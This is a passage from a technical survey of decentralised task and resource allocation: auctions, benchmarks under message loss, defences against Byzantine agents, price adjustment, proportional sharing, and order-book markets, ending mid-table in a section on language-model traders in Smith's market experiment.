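Both agents first bid for task 1, and agent 1 wins with a bid of 10. Agent 2 is left with task 2, which is worth nothing to it, so total welfare is 10. The best allocation gives task 2 to agent 1 and task 1 to agent 2, each worth 9, for a total of 18. If each were worth 9.9, greedy bidding would still yield 10, while the best total would be 19.8.

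Greedy awards lose at most half the value of the best allocation. Each award uses up one agent and one task, so it rules out at most two pairings from the best allocation, one involving that agent and one involving that task. Both pairings were still available at the time, so neither is worth more than the award.

A central auctioneer that accepted the highest bid first would also produce a welfare of 10, so this loss is not due to the lack of an auctioneer. The contract net might do better by luck. If someone announced task 2 first, agent 1 would take it at 9, agent 2 would then take task 1 at 9, and welfare would be 18.

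For bundles, the guarantee depends on diminishing marginal values, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to an agent because the agent has taken on other tasks. Let $u(j, m)$ be the value that task $j$ adds for an agent that already has the set of tasks $m$. The condition is

$$u(j, m') \ge u(j, m) \quad \text{whenever } m' \subset m$$

The flood example satisfies this condition, because the dam is worth 8 on its own and 6 after the bridge. The paper on vehicle fleets reports that, under the same condition, a later decentralised algorithm guarantees 63% of the best possible welfare if an extra task never lowers an agent's total value, and 37% otherwise.

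If winning one item can make another worth more to an agent, the agents may never agree. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) gives an example with two items, A and C. Agent 1 bids 10 for A and then, holding A, bids 30 for C. Agent 2 bids 10 for C and then 20 for A. When they compare bids, agent 1 has lost A and so has to release C as well, and agent 2 has lost C and so has to release A. Both now have nothing, so they make the same bids again and repeat the cycle forever. They could break the cycle by never bidding more for a later item than for an earlier one. All four bids would then be 10, and the tie-breaking rule would decide who gets each item. But these bids would understate some values, so the allocation might be worse.

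Travel often breaks the condition. Once a robot has agreed to drive to the far end of a warehouse, a second errand there adds almost no travel. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this by having robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks to minimise the team's total travel. In its tests, the median solution was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the optimum than the bundle algorithm's. The robots also needed fewer rounds, because one bid can settle a whole group. Every configuration tested stayed above roughly 90% of the optimum and settled within 14 rounds.

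### What lost messages do

The guarantees assume that messages eventually get through. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, September 2026) compared six methods when many messages are lost. It simulated four robots visiting ten targets on a 19 by 19 grid. Each method was tested on 500 generated layouts under 25 communication conditions, one perfect and 24 with losses that were independent, came in bursts or grew with distance. Three of the methods needed separate settings for different goals, which brought the total to 112,500 simulations.

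The two goals can pull in different directions. A team that wants to finish quickly should keep its longest individual route short, while a team that wants to save energy should minimise its total travel. The six methods were:

- **CBAA**, the consensus-based auction with one task per robot.
- **ACBBA**, a version of the bundle algorithm for robots that act at different times.
- **PI**, in which robots compete on how much each target adds to their routes. A robot that loses a target keeps the rest of its route.
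- **HIPC**, in which each robot predicts its teammates' choices, plans around them and then compares plans with them.
- **DMCHBA**, in which each robot works out the whole team's allocation for itself and sends no bids.
- **DGA**, a genetic algorithm. Each robot keeps 30 plans for the whole team, repeatedly combines and alters them, and shares improvements.

The table gives average distances in grid steps and the number of messages per step of travel, over the 24 conditions with losses. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving. A plan counted as stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds. Lott and Honary left CBAA out of this test because it cannot plan several targets per robot.

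| Method | Longest route | Total travel | Messages per step | Stable plans out of 100, no losses | Stable plans out of 100, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 | not tested | not tested |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 98 | 9 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 | 70 | 3 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 100 | 4 |

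With half of the messages lost, ACBBA and PI often found a complete plan but failed to keep it. ACBBA found one in 35 trials and kept it in 9. DGA found a complete plan in only 5 trials. On larger problems, with 25 or 50 targets, DGA never found one even when only a quarter of the messages were lost.

In theory, random message loss should only delay an auction of this kind. If the robots sent their full tables every round and half of the messages were lost, an update would take two rounds on average to cross each link. The benchmark's version of ACBBA sends only changed entries, so one lost message may leave a robot with an outdated entry. This is a likely reason for its failures, although the benchmark did not test it separately. This version's bids also depend on travel distance, which can break the condition of diminishing values.

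Unstable plans did less harm once the robots started moving. Averaged over the conditions with message loss, ACBBA's longest route was only about 10% longer than DGA's, because the robots could correct their mistakes as they went. Robots also made redundant visits when news of completed targets was lost. When the goal was to minimise total travel, PI's robots made an average of 3.4 visits per mission to targets a teammate had already completed, compared with 1.2 for DGA and 1.3 for HIPC.

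### A method that sends no bids

DMCHBA's robots agree because they apply the same rules to the same data, as replicas of an auctioneer do. Each robot makes enough copies of every team member to cover all the targets. It then uses the Hungarian method, a standard exact procedure, to find the best one-to-one matching of copies with targets. Finally, it visits the targets matched with its own copies.

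In the two-agent example, each agent would calculate that the best total is 18 and take its part of that plan, so this method avoids the greedy auction's mistake. But the agents need the same data. If agent 1 has outdated information and thinks task 1 is worth 0 to agent 2, it will go to task 1 itself. Agent 2, which has the correct numbers, will go there too, and nobody will do task 2.

The stability test could not expose this weakness because every robot knew all the targets and starting positions. DMCHBA sent no messages, so lost messages could not affect it. HIPC had a similar advantage, because robots with the same information can predict one another well. Robots in real teams often learn about tasks at different times, and may not do as well.

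The simulated missions were a fairer test because the robots relied on reports of one another's positions, which could get lost. When 40% of messages were lost at random, the longest route grew from 22.1 to 24.9 steps with DMCHBA and from 21.9 to 24.4 with DGA. Sending no bids therefore slowed the robots only slightly. It also kept communication to a minimum, though the robots still had to send position reports and warnings to avoid collisions.

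DMCHBA's main drawback was that its robots travelled about a third farther in total than HIPC's. It divides the targets fairly evenly, which keeps the longest route short but can send several robots to an area that one could have covered alone.

DMCHBA's calculations were also quick. Planning for ten targets with DMCHBA took the whole team a median of 5 milliseconds of computing time, compared with 53 for HIPC, 87 for ACBBA, 166 for PI and 1,346 for DGA. Planning for 50 targets took about 0.15 seconds with DMCHBA and more than five minutes with ACBBA. During missions with 50 targets, however, ACBBA took only 0.26 seconds in total, compared with 0.96 for DMCHBA and 37 for DGA. ACBBA was probably faster than DMCHBA here because it planned just two targets ahead. A team with limited processors might therefore choose another method over DGA and accept slightly longer routes, while HIPC suits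 a team that mainly wants to save energy.

Lott and Honary did not use physical robots, obstacles or tasks that appear partway through a mission. They also counted messages without measuring their length. In an earlier benchmark that they cite, the longest route was generally shortest with ACBBA, but that benchmark did not include DGA or DMCHBA.

### One lying robot

False messages can do more damage than lost ones. In a team with a shared goal, the false ones would come from a software fault, a broken sensor or an intruder who has taken over a robot.

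Mirzaei and Esposito found one such weakness with Alloy, a tool that turns a protocol description into a large logic puzzle and searches for cases in which a required property fails. They required all agents to agree on the winners and bids by the time the protocol should have finished. When all the agents followed the rules, the only failure was the endless cycle that arises when values increase and agents release later items. When Mirzaei and Esposito removed the rule against bidding again for a lost item, Alloy found cases in which the agents never agreed. Even with three agents and two items, the puzzle had about 190,000 clauses and took almost two hours to check.

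An attacker can exploit this. In the line of five robots, robot 1 might bid 8 for a task while an intruder controls robot 5, which has already lost with a bid of 2. Robot 5 now bids 9, and four rounds later robot 1 receives the new bid and gives up the task. Robot 5 then withdraws, waits for robot 1 to claim the task again, and bids 9 again. Each change takes four rounds to cross the network, so a few messages can keep the whole team from settling on an assignment. Mirzaei and Esposito call this a rebidding attack. Their search covered only small networks. It shows that the attack exists, but finding no other failures does not prove that larger networks are safe.

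A lying agent can do harm even if it never bids twice. In the two-agent example, a third agent could bid 100 for both tasks and then do neither, reducing welfare from 10 to 0. The protocol limits how many tasks each agent may take, but a liar can ignore the limit unless the others check it. Choosing the highest bid does not prevent this, because a single false bid beats every honest one and reaches everyone within $D$ rounds. False messages can also do harm when agents adjust prices locally.

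A robot that relays messages can send different false messages to different neighbours. Suppose five robots are connected in a line, and robot 3, in the middle, tells robots 1 and 2 that robot 5 has won a task but tells robots 4 and 5 that robot 1 has won it. Each side then leaves the task to a robot on the other side. Robot 3 is the only link between them, so neither side can check what the other was told.

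### What the defences achieve

Mirzaei and Esposito suggest that every agent sign its messages and keep a record of its direct neighbours' bids. In the line, robot 4 would know that robot 5 had already lost the task at 2 and would ignore its bid of 9. If robot 3 could not forge signatures, it could no longer invent bids for the robots at either end, but it could still hold back their messages. Mirzaei and Esposito leave a full analysis of these defences to later work.

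A robot can have an honest reason to raise its bid. In the flood example, robot 1 raised its bid for the dam from 6 to 8 after losing the bridge. A neighbour that rejected every higher bid would block this, so the neighbour needs to know the order in which robot 1 built its bundle to tell an honest raise from an attack. Signatures and bid records also don't stop a robot from bidding 100 from the start, because that breaks no rule about rebidding.

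Research on consensus among agents in general has gone further. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) calls an algorithm resilient if every normal agent achieves its goal whatever the attackers do. In a common approach, agents ignore the most extreme values they receive and average the rest. This works for quantities such as a shared temperature estimate, where the right answer lies in the middle, but an auction needs to find the highest honest bid. If honest robots bid 10, 7 and 4 and a liar bids 100, ignoring the highest bid correctly gives the task to the robot that bid 10. If nobody lies, the same rule wrongly gives it to the robot that bid 7.

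Robots can instead try to identify the liar. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024) assumes that agents can gather evidence about whether to trust each neighbour. It covers attackers that misbehave only some of the time, which can defeat tests with a fixed threshold. The chance of misjudging a neighbour shrinks geometrically with more evidence, so after some finite but unpredictable time every honest agent has classified its neighbours correctly. The agents then converge on a common value, although earlier false messages may have shifted it by an amount that the paper bounds. An auction might recover more completely, because its tables record who made each bid, so robots that have identified a liar can delete its bids and run the auction again. They cannot recover the time lost before then, and a liar that waits for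 an important task may need only one false bid to do harm.

The honest robots also need to share what they learn. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) proposes a common blocklist built from robots' accusations against one another. An accusation doesn't settle who is at fault, since the accuser may be lying. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), robots vote on a question, and those on the winning side gain reputation tokens while those who vote against it lose them. The paper also recommends penalising robots that abstain. A team could adapt this to auctions by taking tokens from robots that win tasks but don't complete them. The paper warns that reputation systems can create new weaknesses if attackers find illegitimate ways to acquire tokens. A robot could also behave well until it had enough reputation to do serious damage.

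None of these later methods was designed for task auctions, so how well they would protect such an auction is largely untested. Robot teams have an advantage over purely digital ones because their members can often check each other's claims by looking. If a robot says it is two metres from a crate, a neighbour with a camera may be able to see whether it is.

### The same auction among rivals

These methods are unsuitable for agents with different owners, because agents pay nothing for bidding high. If A, B and C used the consensus-based auction to allocate the two computing slots, C could take B's slot by bidding 8 instead of its true value of 4.

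*Decentralized Combinatorial Auctions for Multi-Unit Resource Allocation* (Yen and Sun, 2018) adds payments to an auction that self-interested bidders run without an auctioneer. Each agent wants a particular combination of resources and needs to communicate only with agents that want some of the same ones. In an example with seven bidders, one can tell whether it has won after hearing from only three others. Each winner calculates its own payment, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. In simulations, the agents chose the same winners as a central auctioneer that used the same ranking of bids, but the winning bids and payments were lower.

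The agents have to show one another their bids, so each can wait to see the others' bids and then revise its own. Truthful bidding is therefore no longer guaranteed to be best. Yen and Sun prove that a winner still cannot reduce its payment by changing only its own bid. But a winner that calculates its own payment might report a smaller one. Parkes and Shneidman address this problem by preventing each agent from handling the number that sets its price.

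## Allocation by prices that agents adjust locally

The auctions described so far pick a winner for each task or item. Agents can share divisible resources such as bandwidth, electricity and processor time in any proportion, so a price per unit can allocate them instead. Each agent decides how much to take at the current price, which rises when the agents together want more than the available capacity and falls when they want less.

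### Raising and lowering the price

Suppose a network link has a capacity of 10, and agents 1 and 2 value $x$ units of it at $6\log x$ and $4\log x$. Each extra unit is worth less to an agent than the one before. At price $p$, agent 1 gains most by choosing the $x$ that maximises $6\log x - px$, which is $6/p$. Agent 2 chooses $4/p$. The link's operator adds up the requests and sets the next price:

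$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\left(\sum_i x_i(p_t) - C\right)$$

Here $C$ is the capacity and $\eta$ is the step size, which controls how strongly the price reacts. The table starts from a price of 2 and uses a step size of 0.1.

| Round | Price | Agent 1 wants | Agent 2 wants | Demand minus capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 5.14 | 3.43 | −1.43 |
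| 4 | 1.02 | 5.86 | 3.91 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | −0.01 |

The price settles at 1, where the agents take 6 and 4 units. This allocation is efficient because one more unit would be worth 1 to either agent, so shifting capacity between them cannot raise welfare. The operator sees only the agents' requests, not their utility functions. If the agents share a goal, they can use the price as a signal without paying it. In a market they have to pay it, because otherwise each could request more than it needs for free.

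The economist Léon Walras described this process, known as tâtonnement (French for "groping"), in 1874. He thought it a natural account of how prices move, as Goktas, Chura and colleagues recount in *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025). If each good has its own seller, each seller can adjust its price using only the demand for that good.

### When prices settle and when they cycle

The step must not be too large. In the example, any step below 0.2 brings the price to 1. With a step of 0.22, the price ends up alternating between about 0.77 and 1.43, so the agents ask for 13 units in one round and 7 in the next. A step of 0.5 would take the price from 2 straight to −0.5.

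With several goods, convergence also depends on how the price of one affects demand for the others. Goods are gross substitutes if raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. Similar servers usually qualify, because agents switch to one when another becomes more expensive. In 1958, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that prices converge to equilibrium, where demand matches supply, if they adjust continuously in a class of markets that includes those with gross substitutes. Later work proved that adjusting prices in steps also brings them close to equilibrium.

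Complementary goods, which agents use together, can keep prices from reaching equilibrium. If every processor needs a fixed amount of memory, a higher price for processors also reduces demand for memory. Herbert Scarf found a market with three goods and three consumers who want goods in fixed proportions. Prices that adjust continuously in this market circle the equilibrium forever, and they spiral away from it if they change in steps.

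Whether prices converge also depends on where agents get their money. In a Fisher market, agents spend fixed budgets. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2024) lists results showing that prices in these markets can converge even when agents want goods in fixed proportions. Scarf's consumers get their money by selling goods they own, so a price change also alters how much they can spend. The virtual currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose would give agents fixed budgets until they received more of it.

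Perfectly interchangeable goods cause a different problem, because demand can jump from one to the other. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) gives an example with two such goods and one buyer, who has a budget of 1 and spends it all on whichever is cheaper. Suppose there is one unit of each good, the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, and the step is 0.1. The buyer asks for two units of the first good and none of the second. The first price rises to 0.6 and the second falls to 0.5, so the buyer switches, and the prices keep swapping places. Both prices would be 0.5 at equilibrium. Nan and colleagues prove that prices quickly come within a certain distance of equilibrium when value is proportional to quantity. A smaller step shrinks this distance.

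Price adjustment can fail to reach equilibrium when agents divide up chores, which are tasks they would rather avoid. The price of a chore is what an agent earns for doing it. If each agent has to earn a fixed amount, higher pay lets it do less work, so raising the pay for a neglected chore can leave even more of it undone. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) proves that simple price adjustment can diverge even when prices start very close to equilibrium, whatever the step size.

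Goktas and colleagues propose a way to make prices converge in markets like Scarf's. Sellers try out new prices, observe the demand, and then use that demand to adjust the original prices. The method converges in Scarf's market as long as demand does not change too abruptly along the way. It also converged in tests with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods. The condition on demand is hard to check in advance, so Goktas and colleagues first searched for a step size that satisfied it. Prices still converged in further tests with step sizes that did not.

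### Time slots and other whole units

Market-oriented programming is Michael Wellman's approach to designing computer systems as markets. The designer decides which resources the programs trade and how their bids determine prices. Each program then only has to work out what is worth buying at those prices. But when goods come in whole units, equilibrium prices may not exist. *Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling* (Wellman, Walsh and colleagues, 2001) examines this problem.

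Wellman and colleagues give the example of a factory that sells eight one-hour slots to customers whose jobs have different lengths, deadlines and values. With the first three slots at $6.25 and the rest at $3.25, each customer can buy the slots it likes best without conflict. The resulting schedule is worth $40.50, the highest possible total. They prove that an allocation is always efficient in this sense if prices make everyone's preferred choices compatible.

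Prices that match demand to supply may not exist. Suppose there are two slots. Agent 1 would pay 3 for both together and nothing for one alone, while agent 2 would pay 2 for either slot. The efficient allocation gives both to agent 1. Agent 2 will want a slot unless each costs at least 2, but agent 1 will not pay 4 for the pair. At 1.40 a slot, the agents want three slots between them, and at 1.60 they want only one, so the prices could rise and fall forever.

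Equilibrium prices always exist if each agent wants only one slot. In the auction of two slots among A, B and C, who value a slot at 10, 7 and 4, any price between 4 and 7 is an equilibrium. Equilibrium prices also exist if the slots are gross substitutes. For other cases, Wellman and colleagues consider adding markets for combinations of slots, which brings back the difficult problem of choosing which bids for bundles win.

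### Paying for a share

The calculations for the network link assumed that each agent treats the price as fixed. An agent that uses a large share of the link might notice that it can lower the price by asking for less. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, worked out how much harm this can do under proportional sharing, a rule that Frank Kelly analysed in 1997. Each agent $i$ chooses a payment $w_i$ and receives

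$$x_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,C$$

The price per unit is the total payment divided by the capacity. If agents 1 and 2 pay 6 and 4, the price is 1 and they again receive 6 and 4. Kelly proved that agents who take the price as given reach the efficient allocation.

Agents that foresee their effect on the price pay less. A higher payment buys agent $i$ more capacity, but it also raises the price of the units it already has. If $U_i'(x_i)$ is the value of one more unit, the agent stops increasing its payment when

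$$U_i'(x_i)\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{C}\right) = p$$

The bracketed term is smallest for agents with large shares, so they hold back the most. In the example, the price falls to about 0.49 and the agents take 5.5 and 4.5. Welfare barely changes, from 16.30 to 16.25, but the operator collects 4.9 instead of 10.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that such agents lose at most a quarter of the best possible welfare. In the worst case, the link has a capacity of 1, one agent values each unit at 1, and a great many small agents value it at less. If the first agent's share is $d$, the stopping condition gives a price of $1-d$. The small agents have almost no effect on the price, so each unit must be worth $1-d$ to them. Total welfare is

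$$d + (1-d)^2$$

This is lowest at $d = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. Giving the whole link to the first agent would yield 1.

The bound applies to two or more agents that share a divisible resource of fixed capacity. Each agent's utility must be measured in money and rise smoothly with the amount it receives, with each extra unit worth no more than the one before. Utility must also not be negative when the agent receives nothing. The example breaks this last condition because $\log x$ falls without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so the bound does not cover it. The agents must also be in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own payment.

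The same bound holds for networks in which agents pay for each link separately. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) show that the possible loss rises to about 34% when supply can expand at a cost.

Software agents may be able to find the equilibrium by trial and error. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) proves that agents with logarithmic utilities reach it under three simple rules for adjusting their bids from round to round. Agents buying several resources can also repeatedly adjust how they spend their money. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (2025) proves that one such method leads to equilibrium when the resources are gross substitutes.

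A different sharing rule can reduce the loss. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, let each agent report a number $\theta_i$ and give it a share in proportion to $\theta_i^{1/\alpha}$, with the same price per unit for everyone. In equilibrium, the agents achieve at least this fraction of the best welfare:

$$\frac{1+2\sqrt{\alpha}}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2}$$

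Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives proportional sharing, which guarantees 3/4 of the best welfare, while $\alpha = 0.01$ guarantees about 99%. But at $\alpha = 0$ the rule becomes a first-price auction in which only the highest bidders receive anything, and $n$ agents may achieve as little as $2/n$ of the best welfare. Very small positive values of $\alpha$ could also be risky in practice. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent that raises its report by 1% multiplies its weight in the division by about 2.7, so a small mistake could shift a lot of capacity.

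### Prices without an operator

All these methods need someone to add up the demand or the payments for each resource. If every resource has its own operator, an operator's crash affects only that resource. But the agents cannot see one another's requests, so they have to trust the operator's total. Some resources have no single operator, such as electricity in a region where many power stations have to meet demand together.

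The agents can then estimate the price themselves. Each agent $i$ keeps its own estimate $p_i$, chooses the best amount at that price, and compares this amount with an equal share of the capacity:

$$q_i = p_i + \eta\left(x_i(p_i) - \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Agent $i$ sends $q_i$ to its neighbours, and its next estimate is a weighted average of $q_i$ and the values it receives from them. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both start at a price of 2 and use a step of 0.2. Agent 1 wants 3 units, which is 2 below an equal share, so it lowers its price to 1.6. Agent 2 wants 2 units, which is 3 below, so it lowers its price to 1.4. The average is 1.5, the same price that the operator set.

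In a larger network, the estimates differ for a while because information about demand spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Wang, Ling and Tian (2024) prove in *Dual-domain Defenses for Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Resource Allocation* that the estimates still converge to the correct price if the network is connected, every agent is honest, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof also requires each agent's cost to curve upwards smoothly as its amount grows.

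### One false price

A single Byzantine neighbour can move this average wherever it likes. Let $m$ be the average of the honest numbers and $w$ the weight that the agent gives to the liar's message. To produce any target price $T$, the liar sends

$$m + \frac{T-m}{w}$$

In an example by Wang and colleagues, each agent supplies $x$ units of a resource, between 0 and 100, at a cost of $x^2$, and the agents have to supply 50 on average. At the correct price of 100 per unit, each supplies 50. If a liar drives an honest agent's price to 0, that agent supplies nothing, and at 200 it supplies 100. If the agent gives the liar's message a weight of 1/16, the liar would send −1,500 to get a price of 0 or 1,700 to get 200. The honest agent then passes the distorted price on to its other neighbours.

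Wang and colleagues defend against this with robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme messages. They filter only the prices, because honest agents should agree on a price but may need very different amounts. Suppose an agent's own estimate is 100 and its five neighbours send 98, 100, 101, 103 and 1,700. The table compares a plain average with three filters for an agent that expects at most one liar. Each rule gives equal weight to the values it keeps.

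| Rule | What the agent does | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages everything | 367.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest messages, then averages | 101.0 |
| Outlier removal | Drops the message farthest from the average of those received, then averages | 100.4 |
| Clipping | Moves every message to within 5 of its own price, then averages | 101.2 |

If the filter is accurate enough, the honest agents' prices converge to a common value that is close to the correct price but not exactly equal to it, so the allocation is only close to efficient. The remaining error depends on how far the filtered price can differ from the honest average, and on whether the filter gives some honest agents more influence than others.

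For the trimmed mean, each agent needs an upper limit $b$ on its number of Byzantine neighbours. It discards $2b$ messages every round, most of them honest if few neighbours are Byzantine. It also needs more than $2b$ honest neighbours, which means at least three even when $b = 1$, so robots connected in a line could not use this defence. The honest agents must also stay connected to one another without the Byzantine ones.

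Wang and colleagues tested the filters on 100 simulated agents with 15 neighbours each. Six of the agents were Byzantine and sent false prices in four ways. Plain averaging failed every time, while all three filters kept the allocation fairly close to optimal. Outlier removal did best and clipping did worst. The filters also worked in a second test, in which one of 54 generators was Byzantine. An earlier defence that filtered estimates of the average amount also limited the damage but left the honest agents with different prices.

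The theory does not guarantee results this good. Let $\rho$ measure how far a filtered price can deviate, relative to the spread of the honest prices. With 94 honest agents, the proof requires $\rho$ to be below about 0.013. In the first test, the lowest bound on $\rho$ that Wang and colleagues calculate is about 0.33, for outlier removal. The filters' success in that test is therefore an experimental finding, and a better-designed attack might do more damage.

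Filtering also cannot stop an agent that follows the procedure but lies about its needs. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker can move the apparent optimum anywhere by falsifying its own cost function. If agent 2 in the link example acted as though its utility were $24\log x$, the price would settle at 3. Agent 2 would take 8 units and leave 2 for agent 1, without sending a suspicious price. It would have to pay 24 for those units in a market, but nothing in a team that uses prices only as signals.

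### Defences when conditions keep changing

The 2024 defence assumes that costs and total demand stay fixed while the agents search for a price. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, extend it to changing conditions, such as the output of wind farms. If everyone is honest and conditions change slowly enough, the average error per period shrinks towards zero. Under attack, the filter can leave some error in every period, so the total error grows in proportion to time. They argue that no defence of this kind can prevent this growth in the worst case. If the agents have similar costs and the false messages are obvious outliers, the filter may remove the error completely.

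Changing conditions also make some filters unsafe, because a filtered price could be larger than every honest price the agent has received, and the excess could grow from round to round. The paper therefore adds a step before outlier removal or clipping. If an agent has at most $b$ Byzantine neighbours, it finds the $(b+1)$-th largest price it has received, by absolute value, and shrinks anything larger to that size. At least one honest neighbour must have sent a price of that size or more, so the Byzantine neighbours can no longer make the filtered price larger than every honest one.

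In a simulation of 60 power stations, two of them Byzantine, the filters made the errors much smaller but did not stop them from accumulating. In a smaller test with six stations, some attacks made the undefended system look cheaper than the best possible plan, because false prices led the honest stations to generate too little power to meet demand.

Agents can also try to identify the liars, as *A Distributed Malicious Agent Detection Scheme for Resilient Power Apportioning in Microgrids* (2024) proposes for small power networks. Excluding a liar would stop its false prices from causing further errors, whereas a filter has to deal with them in every round. But an agent that mistakes honest neighbours for liars would cut them off, and the remaining agents need those connections to agree on a price.

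## Direct trading: order books, bargaining and swaps

Agents can also trade directly with one another, without a common price. Each trade then has its own price, and nobody has to work out in advance what the price should be.

### How an order book works

Most large financial exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time. The highest current offer to buy is the standing bid, and the lowest current offer to sell is the standing ask. In a simple version, a new bid at or above the standing ask trades immediately at the ask price. A bid between the two becomes the new standing bid, and a bid no higher than the standing bid has no effect. Asks follow the same rules in reverse.

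Suppose agents D and E each own one of the two computing slots, which are worth 2 to D and 5 to E. As before, a slot is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Trading might go as follows:

| Offer | Standing bid afterwards | Standing ask afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C bids 3 | 3 | none | |
| E asks 9 | 3 | 9 | |
| B bids 5 | 5 | 9 | |
| D asks 8 | 5 | 8 | |
| C bids 4 | 5 | 8 | No effect |
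| A bids 8 | 5 | 9 | A buys D's slot for 8 |
| E asks 6 | 5 | 6 | |
| B bids 6 | 3 | none | B buys E's slot for 6 |

The slots end up with A and B, which is the efficient allocation, even though no agent revealed its value and nobody calculated a price. But the result depends on the order of events. If D had accepted C's opening bid of 3, C and D would each have gained 1, but A and B would have had only E's slot left to compete for. The slots would have gone to A and C, and welfare would have been 14 instead of 17.

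*The Structure and Behaviour of the Continuous Double Auction*, a thesis on using such markets to control computer systems, describes the format as efficient without a centralised auctioneer. Nobody has to solve a large optimisation problem, because each new offer only has to be compared with the best one on the other side. But a single exchange usually still does an auctioneer's work. It keeps the order book, collects the offers, decides which arrived first, applies the pricing rule and announces the trades. Trading stops when the exchange stops, as happened at CME in November 2025.

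### Human traders and random ones

The classic evidence for this format comes from classroom experiments that Vernon Smith began in 1955. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Participants raised their hands and called out offers, and anyone on the other side could accept. A buyer and seller who agreed on a price dropped out until the next trading period, when everyone could trade again with the same cards.

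In the first test, the 11 buyers held cards with numbers from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and so did the 11 sellers. Supply equals demand at $2.00, where six pairs can trade. None of the participants knew this, but their average price moved from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the fifth. Smith's measure of how far prices were from equilibrium, their standard deviation around $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00, fell from 11.8% to 3.5%.

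The records also show how much of the possible gain the traders achieved. Pairing the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, then the next two, and so on, yields gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and nothing, for a total of $7.50. In the fifth period, six pairs traded, and the equilibrium price would have excluded none of these traders, so they achieved the full $7.50. In the fourth period, a seventh pair traded. All prices were between $1.70 and $2.25, so the extra buyer must have had the $1.75 card and the extra seller the $2.25 card. Including them reduced the total gain by $0.50, to 93% of the maximum.

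Smith thought it was important that the traders did not collude and that everyone heard every offer. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, buyers and sellers had walked around haggling in pairs, so there was little competition between bidders. When every seller in one of Smith's markets had the same cost, $3.10, the average price was still $3.32 in the fourth period, perhaps because sellers would have earned nothing at equilibrium. Owners of identical servers might hold out in the same way. Prices also tended less strongly towards equilibrium when only sellers could make offers, as in an ordinary shop.

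Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether these results depend on people's skill and their learning from one period to the next. They replaced people with programs that made random offers, learned nothing and had no strategy. The markets still came close to 100% efficiency when no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the market.

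An example shows why the restriction helps. Suppose E asks 5 for its slot, and A, B and C take turns at random, each bidding a random amount from 0 up to its own value. A's bid reaches 5 half the time, B's 29% of the time, and C's never. A therefore gets the slot about 64% of the time and B gets it otherwise, so the winner's average value for the slot is 8.9. If all three could bid anything from 0 to 10, each would be equally likely to win, and the average would be 7.

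*Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* found that random traders' prices were significantly more volatile than people's. LiCalzi and colleagues found that random traders' efficiency depends on the market's resampling rule, which governs when traders draw new prices. That finding fits the original conclusion, which Sunder (2022) restated three decades later in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, that the gains from trade seem to come from the rules and structure of markets.

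### Language models in Smith's market

In September 2026, Struski, Swistak and colleagues reported in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that capable AI agents do not always trade efficiently, even though random programs can. They recreated Smith's first test with language models as the 11 buyers and 11 sellers. They ran ten markets per model, each with copies of that model trading for five rounds.

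A round had up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded and showed it the standing bid and ask, the history of offers and its own card price. The agent could make an offer or decline. In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible $7.50 that the traders achieved, and the figures for models are averages over the ten runs. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figures for Smith's participants, so those in the table are calculated from his records of who traded.

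| Traders | Trades per round | Price dispersion, first round | Price dispersion, last round | Efficiency, first round | Efficiency, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
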